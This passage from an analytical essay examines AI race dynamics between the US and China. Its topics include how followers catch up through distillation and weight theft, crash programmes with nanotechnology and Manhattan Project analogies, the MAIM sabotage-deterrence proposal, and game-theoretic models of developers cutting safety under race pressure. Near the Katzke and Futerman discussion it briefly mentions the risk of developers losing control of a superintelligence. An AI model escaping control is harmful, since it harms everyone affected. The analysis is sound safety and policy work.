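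Followers can often reproduce a method without copying any outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do much better on hard problems if it was trained to reason at length before answering. Several companies built their own versions within months. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's R1 needed about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. As with Japan's announcement in the nanotechnology scenario, the first success showed others that the effort was worthwhile.

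A company short of chips also has a strong reason to look for algorithms that need less computing power, and DeepSeek has found several. Epoch AI doubts that this gives followers an overall advantage. Companies with more computing power can test more ideas, and they can read DeepSeek's papers too. If both sides adopt the same algorithms, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. Even a follower that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

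Some training materials also get cheaper with time. ChinaTalk reports that leading companies pay a premium for the newest training data and practice exercises, which suppliers often sell to others for much less a few months later.

Researchers who move between the leaders and their rivals carry knowledge both ways, but the leaders currently pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, but that may be changing. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number of them now stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

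Stealing a model's weights could close the gap faster than any of these methods. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Soviet engineers still had to build a bomb from the descriptions their spies sent home, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. A thief could also take an unreleased model, which rivals cannot copy through distillation. But the thief would need enough chips to run the model on a large scale, and the weights would not include the training data or the methods for making the next model. One theft might therefore erase a lead for a few months without giving the thief the means to keep up.

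### What could make the leads longer?

The simplest way to lengthen a lead is to acquire more chips than the followers can. American companies are building data centres on a scale that Epoch AI considers larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. China's access to advanced chips is limited by what its own factories can make and by American export controls.

Anthropic says the controls have been very successful, and that Chinese companies have kept close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and illicit distillation. The company competes with those Chinese firms, so it has an interest in stricter rules. Epoch AI makes the same argument more cautiously. It guesses that the lag has not changed much over the years because the difference in computing power has not changed much either. It thinks the gap could widen over the next two or three years, but is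 much less sure about the longer term, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or eventually make better ones. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was improving on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks.

Some Chinese developers are worried too. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and the crackdown on distillation took effect together. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

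On IFP's figures, however, stricter controls that doubled the American chip advantage from 16 times to 32 times would extend the expected lead by only about three months, before allowing for anything the followers copied. Gubrud made a similar point about nanotechnology. An effective ban on distillation would add about twice as much to the lead as the extra chips.

A leader can also keep its best model for its own use, which prevents followers from distilling it. This can make the real lead longer than the published lag, which is measured between public releases. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases its equal in November. The published lag is seven months, but the true lag is ten. ChinaTalk estimates that unreleased models add about two months to the real American lead, because Chinese companies tend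 to release their models sooner after finishing them.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A leader might gain most from an unreleased model by using it for AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic was assessing its own work, and used its own models to do the rating. Yet the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

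These findings are compatible. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, people did the rest at their usual speed, and the two parts could not overlap. The whole would take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would go about 35 per cent faster. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. Real gains are probably smaller, because a model also takes time and people have to check its work.

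Cunningham and co-authors, also writing in September 2026, concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating progress even if companies stopped adding people and chips. This corresponds to an exponent *β* above 1 in the earlier growth model.

The benchmark scores don't show such an acceleration either. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen in a straight line since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This is only weak evidence against feedback, because nobody knows how points on the index correspond to research speed. Companies also increased their spending enormously over the same period, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how much of the rise came from AI and how much from money.

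If AI becomes better at speeding up AI research, this could favour the companies with the most chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but far from decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A company with 16 times its rival's computing power could run many more copies of an AI researcher, even if both had the same model. The capability gap could then widen without any change in the ratio of chips.

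Followers might also get some of this benefit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) warns that distillation could pass on American gains just as AI begins to accelerate research, and notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped with its own training. Chinese companies seem to have copied programming more than any other skill, and it is the skill AI research needs most. If the leader keeps selling access to its best programming model, it may be helping its rivals speed up their own work.

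We can't tell from the short leads of the past three years how long a future lead would last or how much of an advantage it would give. At the present rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If progress became four times as fast and the follower stayed seven months behind, the gap would be about 33 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the leading models of March 2023 and June 2026. A company that kept its best systems for its own research could gain a lead that large while the public ranking kept changing every seven weeks.

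## Should rivals run crash programmes at the same time?

A lead that may last only a few months can make the government in front worry about losing it and the government behind worry about what its rival will do in the meantime. Either may decide it needs a crash programme. Rivals have four broad options, and each depends on conditions that may not hold.

| Option | What its supporters hope for | What has to be true |
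|---|---|---|
| One national programme | A responsible country finishes first and has time to be careful | It can get well ahead, and its rivals don't attack it first |
| Several national programmes | Nobody gets a monopoly | They finish close together, and the resulting equals can deter each other |
| One international programme | Countries share control and benefits | Governments give up their own programmes, and inspectors can find secret ones |
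| No crash programme | Everybody has more time to prepare | Nobody cheats, and ordinary research doesn't get there soon anyway |

### What does a second programme protect against?

A country without a programme depends on the good behaviour of whoever builds the technology. In *Revolution in a Box*, Cascio (2006) asked the founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology about their main concerns, and they answered that even a medium-sized country would become a superpower if it alone had molecular manufacturing, and probably the only superpower if it was ruthless enough.

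Suppose a rival's programme has a 50 per cent chance of success. If you start one with the same odds, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that the rival alone will get the technology falls from 50 to 25 per cent. There is also a 25 per cent chance that you alone will get it, which is what the rival fears. Both programmes can therefore be sensible precautions, even if neither government wants to dominate the other.

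At least one scientist acted on the argument against monopoly. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb in 1944 and 1945. He said in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly would be dangerous. The fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union got one is weak evidence that he was right, because nobody had used one in the previous four years either.

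Two programmes might also catch each other's mistakes. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recommends "design diversity", in which separate teams solve the same problem independently and then compare their answers. The comparison would probably reveal a fault that one team had built into its machines. Rivals working in secret produce different designs but can't compare them.

### Paying twice for the same lead

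The most obvious drawback of simultaneous programmes is duplication. If a nanofactory costs $20 billion to develop, two countries that work separately spend $40 billion, and each repeats experiments that the other already knows will fail.

Competition makes both countries spend more. In the earlier model of a head start, the lead depends on the ratio of the two budgets. If one country quadruples its spending and the other does the same, both finish sooner, but neither gains on the other. A country would save most of that money if it could be sure its rival would hold back. Haste may also lead both to skip safety checks.

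Even allies can end up in an arms race. In the scenario from the Foresight Institute's *Unbounding the Future*, Japan, Europe and the United States are in a peaceful alliance, formal or informal, when their race begins. Trade disputes and secrecy lead them to build first-strike weapons with technology that could have been used to restore the environment or cure diseases.

### Would equals deter each other?

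Deterrence requires each side to be able to hit back after an attack, so equal strength alone is not enough. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud applies two tests from Cold War strategy. An arms race is stable if a country gains little by speeding up because its rival will match it. A crisis is stable if a country gains little by striking first because the victim can still respond effectively. He thinks a rivalry between countries with equally good self-copying factories would fail both tests.

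The arms race would be unstable because even a short delay could leave a government far behind. Suppose a government sees signs of a rival's build-up and takes an hour to decide they are genuine. At Gubrud's figure of fifteen minutes per copy, the rival has doubled its forces four times and is ahead by 16 to 1. Gubrud thinks an advantage of only a few to one might guarantee the success of a surprise attack. If copying took a day, the government would have two days before the ratio reached 4 to 1.

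Real rivals would never be exactly equal, which adds to the danger. A country with slower machines or less territory could make up for it by starting early and in secret. Once its rivals found out, that country would be tempted to attack before it lost its head start. A superpower watching a newcomer catch up quickly would have a similar reason to attack.

Gubrud expects the crisis to be most unstable where the two sides' forces mix, in the oceans and in space. As each side builds more weapons, the distance between opposing weapons shrinks. If they are 100 metres apart and fire projectiles at a kilometre a second, every shot lands in a tenth of a second. No human commander could react in that time. Even an automatic response would take a little time to detect the attack and relay the order to fire, and an attacker that struck everywhere at once would benefit from that delay.

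Gubrud cites the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a warning. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles, a surprise attack could destroy bombers on the ground with only minutes of warning, so each had a reason to fire first. Gubrud blames this change in technology for the most dangerous period. Afterwards both sides came to accept that neither could win a nuclear war, and the confrontation became less tense.

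Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, also worries about trade. He credits the absence of a third world war to nuclear deterrence and to countries' dependence on each other's goods. A country that could make almost anything from local materials would have less to lose by falling out with its suppliers. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway, so trade may never have protected the peace as well as he suggests. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents and Abuse* considers whether anyone could keep the peace once nanotechnology had military uses, and its answer is "an apprehensive maybe".

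Gubrud's argument is most convincing for a late stage, when factories copy themselves in minutes and weapons fill the seas. Slower early machines would give governments more time to think, and nuclear weapons would presumably still deter an attack. The danger is that countries would use the time to prepare for the next stage.

He recommends that countries agree on arms control before a race begins. He does not recommend that one country try to come first, because he expects several to arrive at about the same time whatever anyone wants. Treaty partners would allow monitoring equipment on their territory to show that they were not mass-producing weapons or preparing factories to do so. He also wants a ban on weapons in orbit, continued nuclear disarmament, and eventually a single international security system under which countries keep their own domestic laws.

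Monitoring of this kind would work much better against slow factories than fast ones, because a country with fast factories could build an arsenal within two days of an inspection that correctly found none. Gubrud expects a weak agreement to collapse in a serious crisis. He also notes that arms control has few natural supporters except a public afraid of war, and that the public is least afraid when an agreement would be easiest to reach.

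### One programme for everybody

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology tried to avoid both a monopoly and a confrontation between equals. Its founders, Treder and Phoenix, wanted development to go as fast as safety allowed. They thought somebody would eventually build a nanofactory, and that the only realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development.

*Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2006) lists what "responsible" meant. There should be no new arms race, and no country, bloc or company should have a monopoly. The benefits should reach as many people as possible. Global rules should protect the environment, and governments should prepare for severe economic disruption.

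National programmes make it hard to satisfy the first two conditions together, because a single programme risks a monopoly and several risk an arms race. Phoenix and Treder's 2003 paper *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* therefore favoured a single development programme, followed by widespread but restricted use of the result. Vandermolen describes their tamper-proof nanofactories, which would let people everywhere have cheap computers and water filters without being able to make missiles.

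An international administration would decide what nanofactories could make. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) explains why no existing organisation seemed suitable. The new body would have to deal with security threats that crossed borders, protect commercial inventions, and still let people invent things and give them away. Treder thought it might take twenty years to create, while Phoenix believed a well-funded programme might produce the technology in ten. On those figures, governments would have to start building the administration a decade before the programme, when most would still doubt that a nanofactory could work.

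Secret programmes are a harder problem. The founders told Cascio that any country able to support a space programme could probably do substantial research on molecular manufacturing. If fifteen such countries joined the agreement, and each had a 10 per cent chance of secretly breaking it, there would be about a 21 per cent chance that all of them complied. The international programme would therefore need very good inspectors, or enough of a lead to finish and distribute its factories before a secret programme succeeded, so it might still end up in a race.

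The administration would also hold the monopoly that its founders wanted to deny everyone else. They saw part of this problem. They thought even a worldwide dictatorship with complete control would be unsafe, since somebody in power might be "insanely stupid", but they also saw a substantial danger of disaster if just a thousand groups had unrestricted access. Their proposal therefore needs an organisation strong enough to stop those groups and accountable enough not to become a dictatorship itself. They offered it as a starting point for research and acknowledged no simple solution existed.

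### Why did Drexler want the democracies to stay ahead?

Drexler's greatest political fear was that an oppressive state would take the lead. Dictators have always needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, but a state with assemblers and advanced AI could do without people. In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, he therefore warns that a totalitarian government might kill its population instead of enslaving it.

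In chapter 12, he considers what the democracies could do about this. If they stopped their own research, a more repressive country would take the lead. A worldwide ban would need a line between permitted and forbidden work, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small and useful steps. Inspectors would also have to find microscopic machines and software, which are much easier to hide than a reactor. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying countries with nuclear weapons. (The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up such technologies in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Treder rejected the idea, partly because it would sacrifice clean water, cheap energy and medical treatments as well.)

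Drexler did not support an all-out national effort either. Too many people would work on it for too long for it to stay secret from the Soviet Union, whose leaders might attack while they still could. He also rejected a balance of power, because a lag of one day could be fatal. He thought joint development with the Soviet Union was more practical than it sounds, since engineers share a technical language and the two countries had flown a joint space mission in 1975. But equal weapons would still leave each side worrying about a surprise attack.

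His remedy was for the democracies to take the lead while frightening their opponents as little as possible. The lead had to be comfortable, because countries that thought they might lose would panic. The democracies would use the time to develop "active shields", automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as an immune system fights bacteria. One of his simpler examples is a system in orbit that fires only at a mass launch of missiles, whichever side launches them. They would let other countries inspect important parts of the shields, keep their institutions as open as possible, and invite the Soviet Union to take part. They would also promise not to threaten any government's control of its own territory.

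The shields would take time to develop because a dangerous replicator is much simpler to design than a defence against every possible one. Meanwhile, scientists could work in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each would contain a workspace no wider than a human hair and a small charge that would burn the contents if anybody broke in. Drexler hoped that automated engineers might eventually do as much design work in a one-year lead as people could do in a million years.

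It is hard to see how the leading countries could be as unthreatening as he wanted. He says in chapter 11 that the leading power would probably use its overwhelming strength to stop opponents from catching up. Shields protecting the whole world from secret replicators would have to search for them inside other countries. The Soviet leadership would have had to trust the democracies not to use that access against it, just as it was losing the means to resist.

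His plan therefore works only if the democracies are well ahead, stay ahead while they build the shields, and convince everybody else of their good intentions. The first condition looked easier to meet in 1986, when he was writing and the democracies led in software and biotechnology, than it would now. If several programmes finish within weeks of each other, the democracies will not have time to build the shields before others catch up.

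### Was the rival really racing?

The Manhattan Project, the best-known crash programme, began as a race against Germany, which turned out to be far behind. German chemists discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because Germany had excellent physicists and had taken control of uranium mines in Czechoslovakia.

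The US Army took charge of the American effort in the summer of 1942, and the first test came about three years later. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1945, or more than $30 billion in today's money. At its peak in 1944 it employed around 125,000 people and took about 0.4 per cent of the country's annual output. More than 80 per cent of the money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

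In early 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war and handed its research to a civilian council. The Americans achieved a sustained chain reaction in a reactor that December, but German scientists never did. An American intelligence mission learned from papers it captured in Strasbourg in November 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project that winter because its original purpose, countering a German bomb, no longer applied. Almost everybody else stayed, and the United States used the bombs against Japan, which had no comparable programme.

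The missile gap was an expensive mistake based on weak evidence. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans.

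The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing Analysis* describes the same thing happening with nanotechnology in a fictional scenario. Russia boasts about military nanotechnology and deploys an impressive network of tiny surveillance devices. The CIA reports that the Russian programme is mostly propaganda, but many officials don't believe the report. The United States announces a "NanoManhattan Project" in 2018. Before the project is fully funded, a privately financed group appears to be about to reveal a nanofactory, while the government has been watching Russia instead.

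Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival, as the CIA did when it expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came. A government therefore can't assume that every alarming report is false. But a crash programme is hard to stop once it has factories, staff and political supporters, so it needs a way to keep checking the threat that prompted it. The Manhattan Project also helped create the next competitor by prompting Stalin's crash programme.

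### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed something very similar to Drexler's remedy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligent AI to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and feared what the Chinese government would do with that advantage. He wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets much better, and predicted that the American government would take over the effort by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, but a two-year lead could provide one. With that longer lead, he thought the United States could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs.

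This works only if China is close enough to be dangerous and the United States can get much further ahead. Both could be true if China keeps up mainly by copying, because better security would then lengthen the lead. It is harder for both to be true if Chinese companies can make most of the progress themselves. The American government must also be willing to give up some of its lead to proceed more carefully.

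In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its first recommendation, with long-term government contracts for AI companies and data centres. Critics pointed out that the commission gave little evidence that the Chinese government was running such a race. The comparison also wrongly implies that American AI companies, which have enormous data centres, are short of money. A national programme could add secrecy, security and control, but it would have less effect on total spending than the Manhattan Project did.

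The choice depends heavily on what each government believes about the other. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to hold back if each could be confident that the other would. These made-up scores show what the American government might think of each outcome:

| | China holds back | China races |
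|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 6 | 3 |

Holding back is better on average for the United States if the chance that China will also hold back is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At 60 per cent, holding back scores 6 and racing 4.8. If a false intelligence report lowers the US estimate to 30 per cent, holding back scores 3 and racing 3.9, so the United States starts a race that neither country wanted. Good inspections could prevent this by giving each side better evidence of what the other is doing.

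Supporters of a race would change one number, raising the value of winning alone to 12. Racing is then better whatever China does, so reassurance will not help, and the countries would need an agreement with penalties for breaking it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a country would gain more by racing alone and winning than by holding back together with its rival.

Katzke and Futerman think a country would be worse off for racing. They start from the racers' own belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If that is true, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack. A technology that powerful would also be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's democratic institutions. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence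 to let one country dominate. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to be merely very useful, but that person also has less reason to want a crash programme.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing would increase the risk of nuclear war and leave less time for safety research to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, and think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk. Their argument depends on there being a reasonable chance that China and the United States could reach an agreement and verify that both sides kept to it.

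### Could the threat of sabotage stop a race?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would be able to see it and would not wait to be dominated. Drexler had the same worry about Soviet leaders in 1986. Hendrycks and his co-authors think deterrence could help keep the peace.

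They call their system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, perhaps with a cyberattack that damages a training run. If that failed, it could attack power stations or data centres. Knowing this, neither side would make the bid. The authors think this is roughly the situation today, and want to make it more stable by agreeing on which attacks count as escalation, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections.

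A threat to sabotage a rival's project works only if carrying it out would make sense. Suppose a government rates being dominated as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 40, and thinks sabotage would start a war half the time. The expected loss from war is then 20, so sabotage is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of domination by more than 20 percentage points. Early in the project, the danger may seem too small to justify sabotage, and late in the project sabotage may no longer be able to stop it, so the government has to recognise the period in between.

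Critics doubt that it could. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford argues that AI has no event as visible and unmistakable as a missile launch. He adds that sabotage would only delay a project, whereas nuclear retaliation would destroy a country. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that spies and large data centres would give rivals enough information to act on, and that deterrence has never required perfectly clear limits.

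Sabotage can also make the victim try harder. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has found that the attack led Iraq to begin a more determined and secret weapons programme. MAIM therefore works only if states can detect a dangerous project, stop it more than once if necessary, and avoid a larger war each time. Inspections would help states detect projects, but governments that could agree on inspections might also be able to agree on limits.

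### Is there a durable lead to win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that racing cannot secure a lasting lead in AI. He says governments are removing safety rules to get ahead, although AI capabilities spread too quickly for anyone to stay ahead. As evidence, he says that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He sees little sense in giving up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears in months.

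His figures are gaps in test scores, which probably exaggerate how fast the lead disappeared. Chinese models were still about seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader measure, but that is much closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years. Supporters of a race have to show either that a crash programme would lengthen the lead a great deal or that AI will soon improve so fast that a seven-month lead is enough to win.

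Abiri's argument also weakens the fear that drives the race. If an American lead would disappear within months, so would a Chinese one, and the United States could recover from coming second unless the leader could do something irreversible in those months, such as disabling its rival's weapons or AI projects. Either government has reason to fear even a short lead by the other if it thinks this is possible.

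## Does a narrow lead make developers cut safety, and can a leader afford to slow down?

A developer with a rival close behind may skip safety work to stay ahead, even if it would prefer to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for a race to build the first powerful AI, but say it can also apply to other technologies that give the first developer a large advantage.

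### How much safety does a leader give up?

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.

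Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader at 0.7 and the follower at 0.4, and that *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth about 0.5 to the follower, while losing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it cuts its safety and wins. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety. Once the leader is down to 0.6, the follower could win only by going below 0.3, and losing is already worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The follower gives up, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. In general,

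leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With the same enmity, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a leader who is 0.5 or more ahead can be completely safe. In this model, a narrow lead makes developers cut safety, and they cut it more if they are hostile to each other.

The table shows the chance of disaster in a few cases, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Each figure is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have.

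| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill both reduce the risk, whatever the teams know. More teams usually increase it, because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

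However, adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and the best of five is seldom weak. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

The most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This depends on the unrealistic assumption that each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the others. Under that assumption, knowing that a rival is close can only encourage a team to take risks. In a real race, a company that saw its rival slow down could slow down too.

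The formula for the leader's safety also depends on the fastest team being certain to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model in which racing improves a country's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Suppose two countries are level, and racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent but makes its technology only 85 per cent safe. If coming second is worth 80 per cent as much as winning safely, a country's expected payoff is 0.90 of the prize when both pause and 0.84 when it races alone, so it has no reason to break a joint pause. If coming second is worth nothing, the payoffs are 0.50 and 0.62, and it should race. Self-interest can therefore support a moratorium, but only if coming second is still worth enough.

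*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that a team gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so teams in the model turn any spare lead into safety. A real company earns more by being further ahead, and may use a spare lead to extend it further instead.

### When can rivals slow down together?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such an agreement is difficult.

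In their model, two firms develop a dangerous technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the more advanced firm, and disappears once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, where the extra profit from passing a stopped rival is no longer worth the risk. A firm is willing to stop there because it knows its rival will notice and do the same.

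If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever can become an equilibrium, meaning neither firm could do better by changing its own plan. Disaster is then certain. But in the main numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, while racing leads to disaster after an average of one period. So slow news would rarely be the main obstacle in such a case.

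Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If the news takes more than 2.3 periods on average, the firms can still coordinate on stopping immediately. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race to disaster, because each would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop. With even faster news, a firm becomes willing to stop first, and cooperation is possible again. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse. (Such low trust is enough only because racing is so dangerous in this example.)

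The main weakness of *Racing to Ruin* is its assumption that stopping is permanent and removes the danger. AI companies can resume training after a pause, and their existing models may remain dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge both problems. They note that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so might lead both to stop earlier, but might also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped. If the danger remained after stopping, a high but constant risk would not discourage racing, since the firms would face it whether or not they stopped.

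In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms can change speed at any time, and a safety threshold rises steadily as safety research improves. There is risk for as long as the more capable firm is above the threshold, and none otherwise. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with the threshold.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 per period, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. Suppose also that the risk above the threshold is constant. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, permanent pacing can't last if the disaster rate is below 0.5 per period, which is about a 39 per cent chance of disaster in one period. If the rate is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Between 0.5 and 1, either is possible, and the outcome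 depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, these boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

In the middle range, a leader can't get its rival to cooperate just by slowing down. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. A leader that paces also gives up its lead, because it waits for the follower to catch up and the two then continue side by side. A company might accept that to avoid a disaster, but a government that relies on its lead for protection probably would not.

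Hidden progress also makes cheating more attractive, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing can still work with longer delays in revealing new capabilities when the technology is more dangerous. With the same profit figures, safety again at half speed and a discount rate of 3 per period, the longest delay at which pacing works is about 0.09 periods when the disaster rate is 0.6, and about 0.61 periods when it is 0.9.

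Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten this delay. They would show whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, which helps its rivals to cooperate. But they might also reveal that two companies were nearly level, which increases the risk in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The benefit seems likely to be larger if the companies have already agreed on a pace and can respond to a breach.

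*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. This is its main weakness as a guide for a leader, because a company with time to spare could move people and chips into safety research to raise the threshold faster. The paper also assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is, while real developers disagree about how much danger a model poses.

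### How long could a leader stop?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, defines catch-up time as the number of months for which a leader could halt immediately and still be ahead. As in the earlier spillover model, his follower advances through its own research and by copying, so it slows down as it gets closer to a leader that has halted. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

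where *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying. Suppose a follower is six points behind and gains one point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. At that speed it would close the gap in six months, but after a halt it takes 12. The gap still shrinks quickly at first, by nearly a sixth in the first month.

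These are close to Gan's figures. He took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated from them that copying must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. If it were 41 per cent, the catch-up time would be 7.6 months, and a follower that had as many chips as the leader and copied nothing would need only 4.4 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same group's range for the lag, four to eight months, and concludes that the leading country has room for about a year of delay.

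The measured Chinese lag of about seven months is within that range, so a year is plausible for the United States as a whole. An individual American company probably has much less time, since its closest competitors may be American too.

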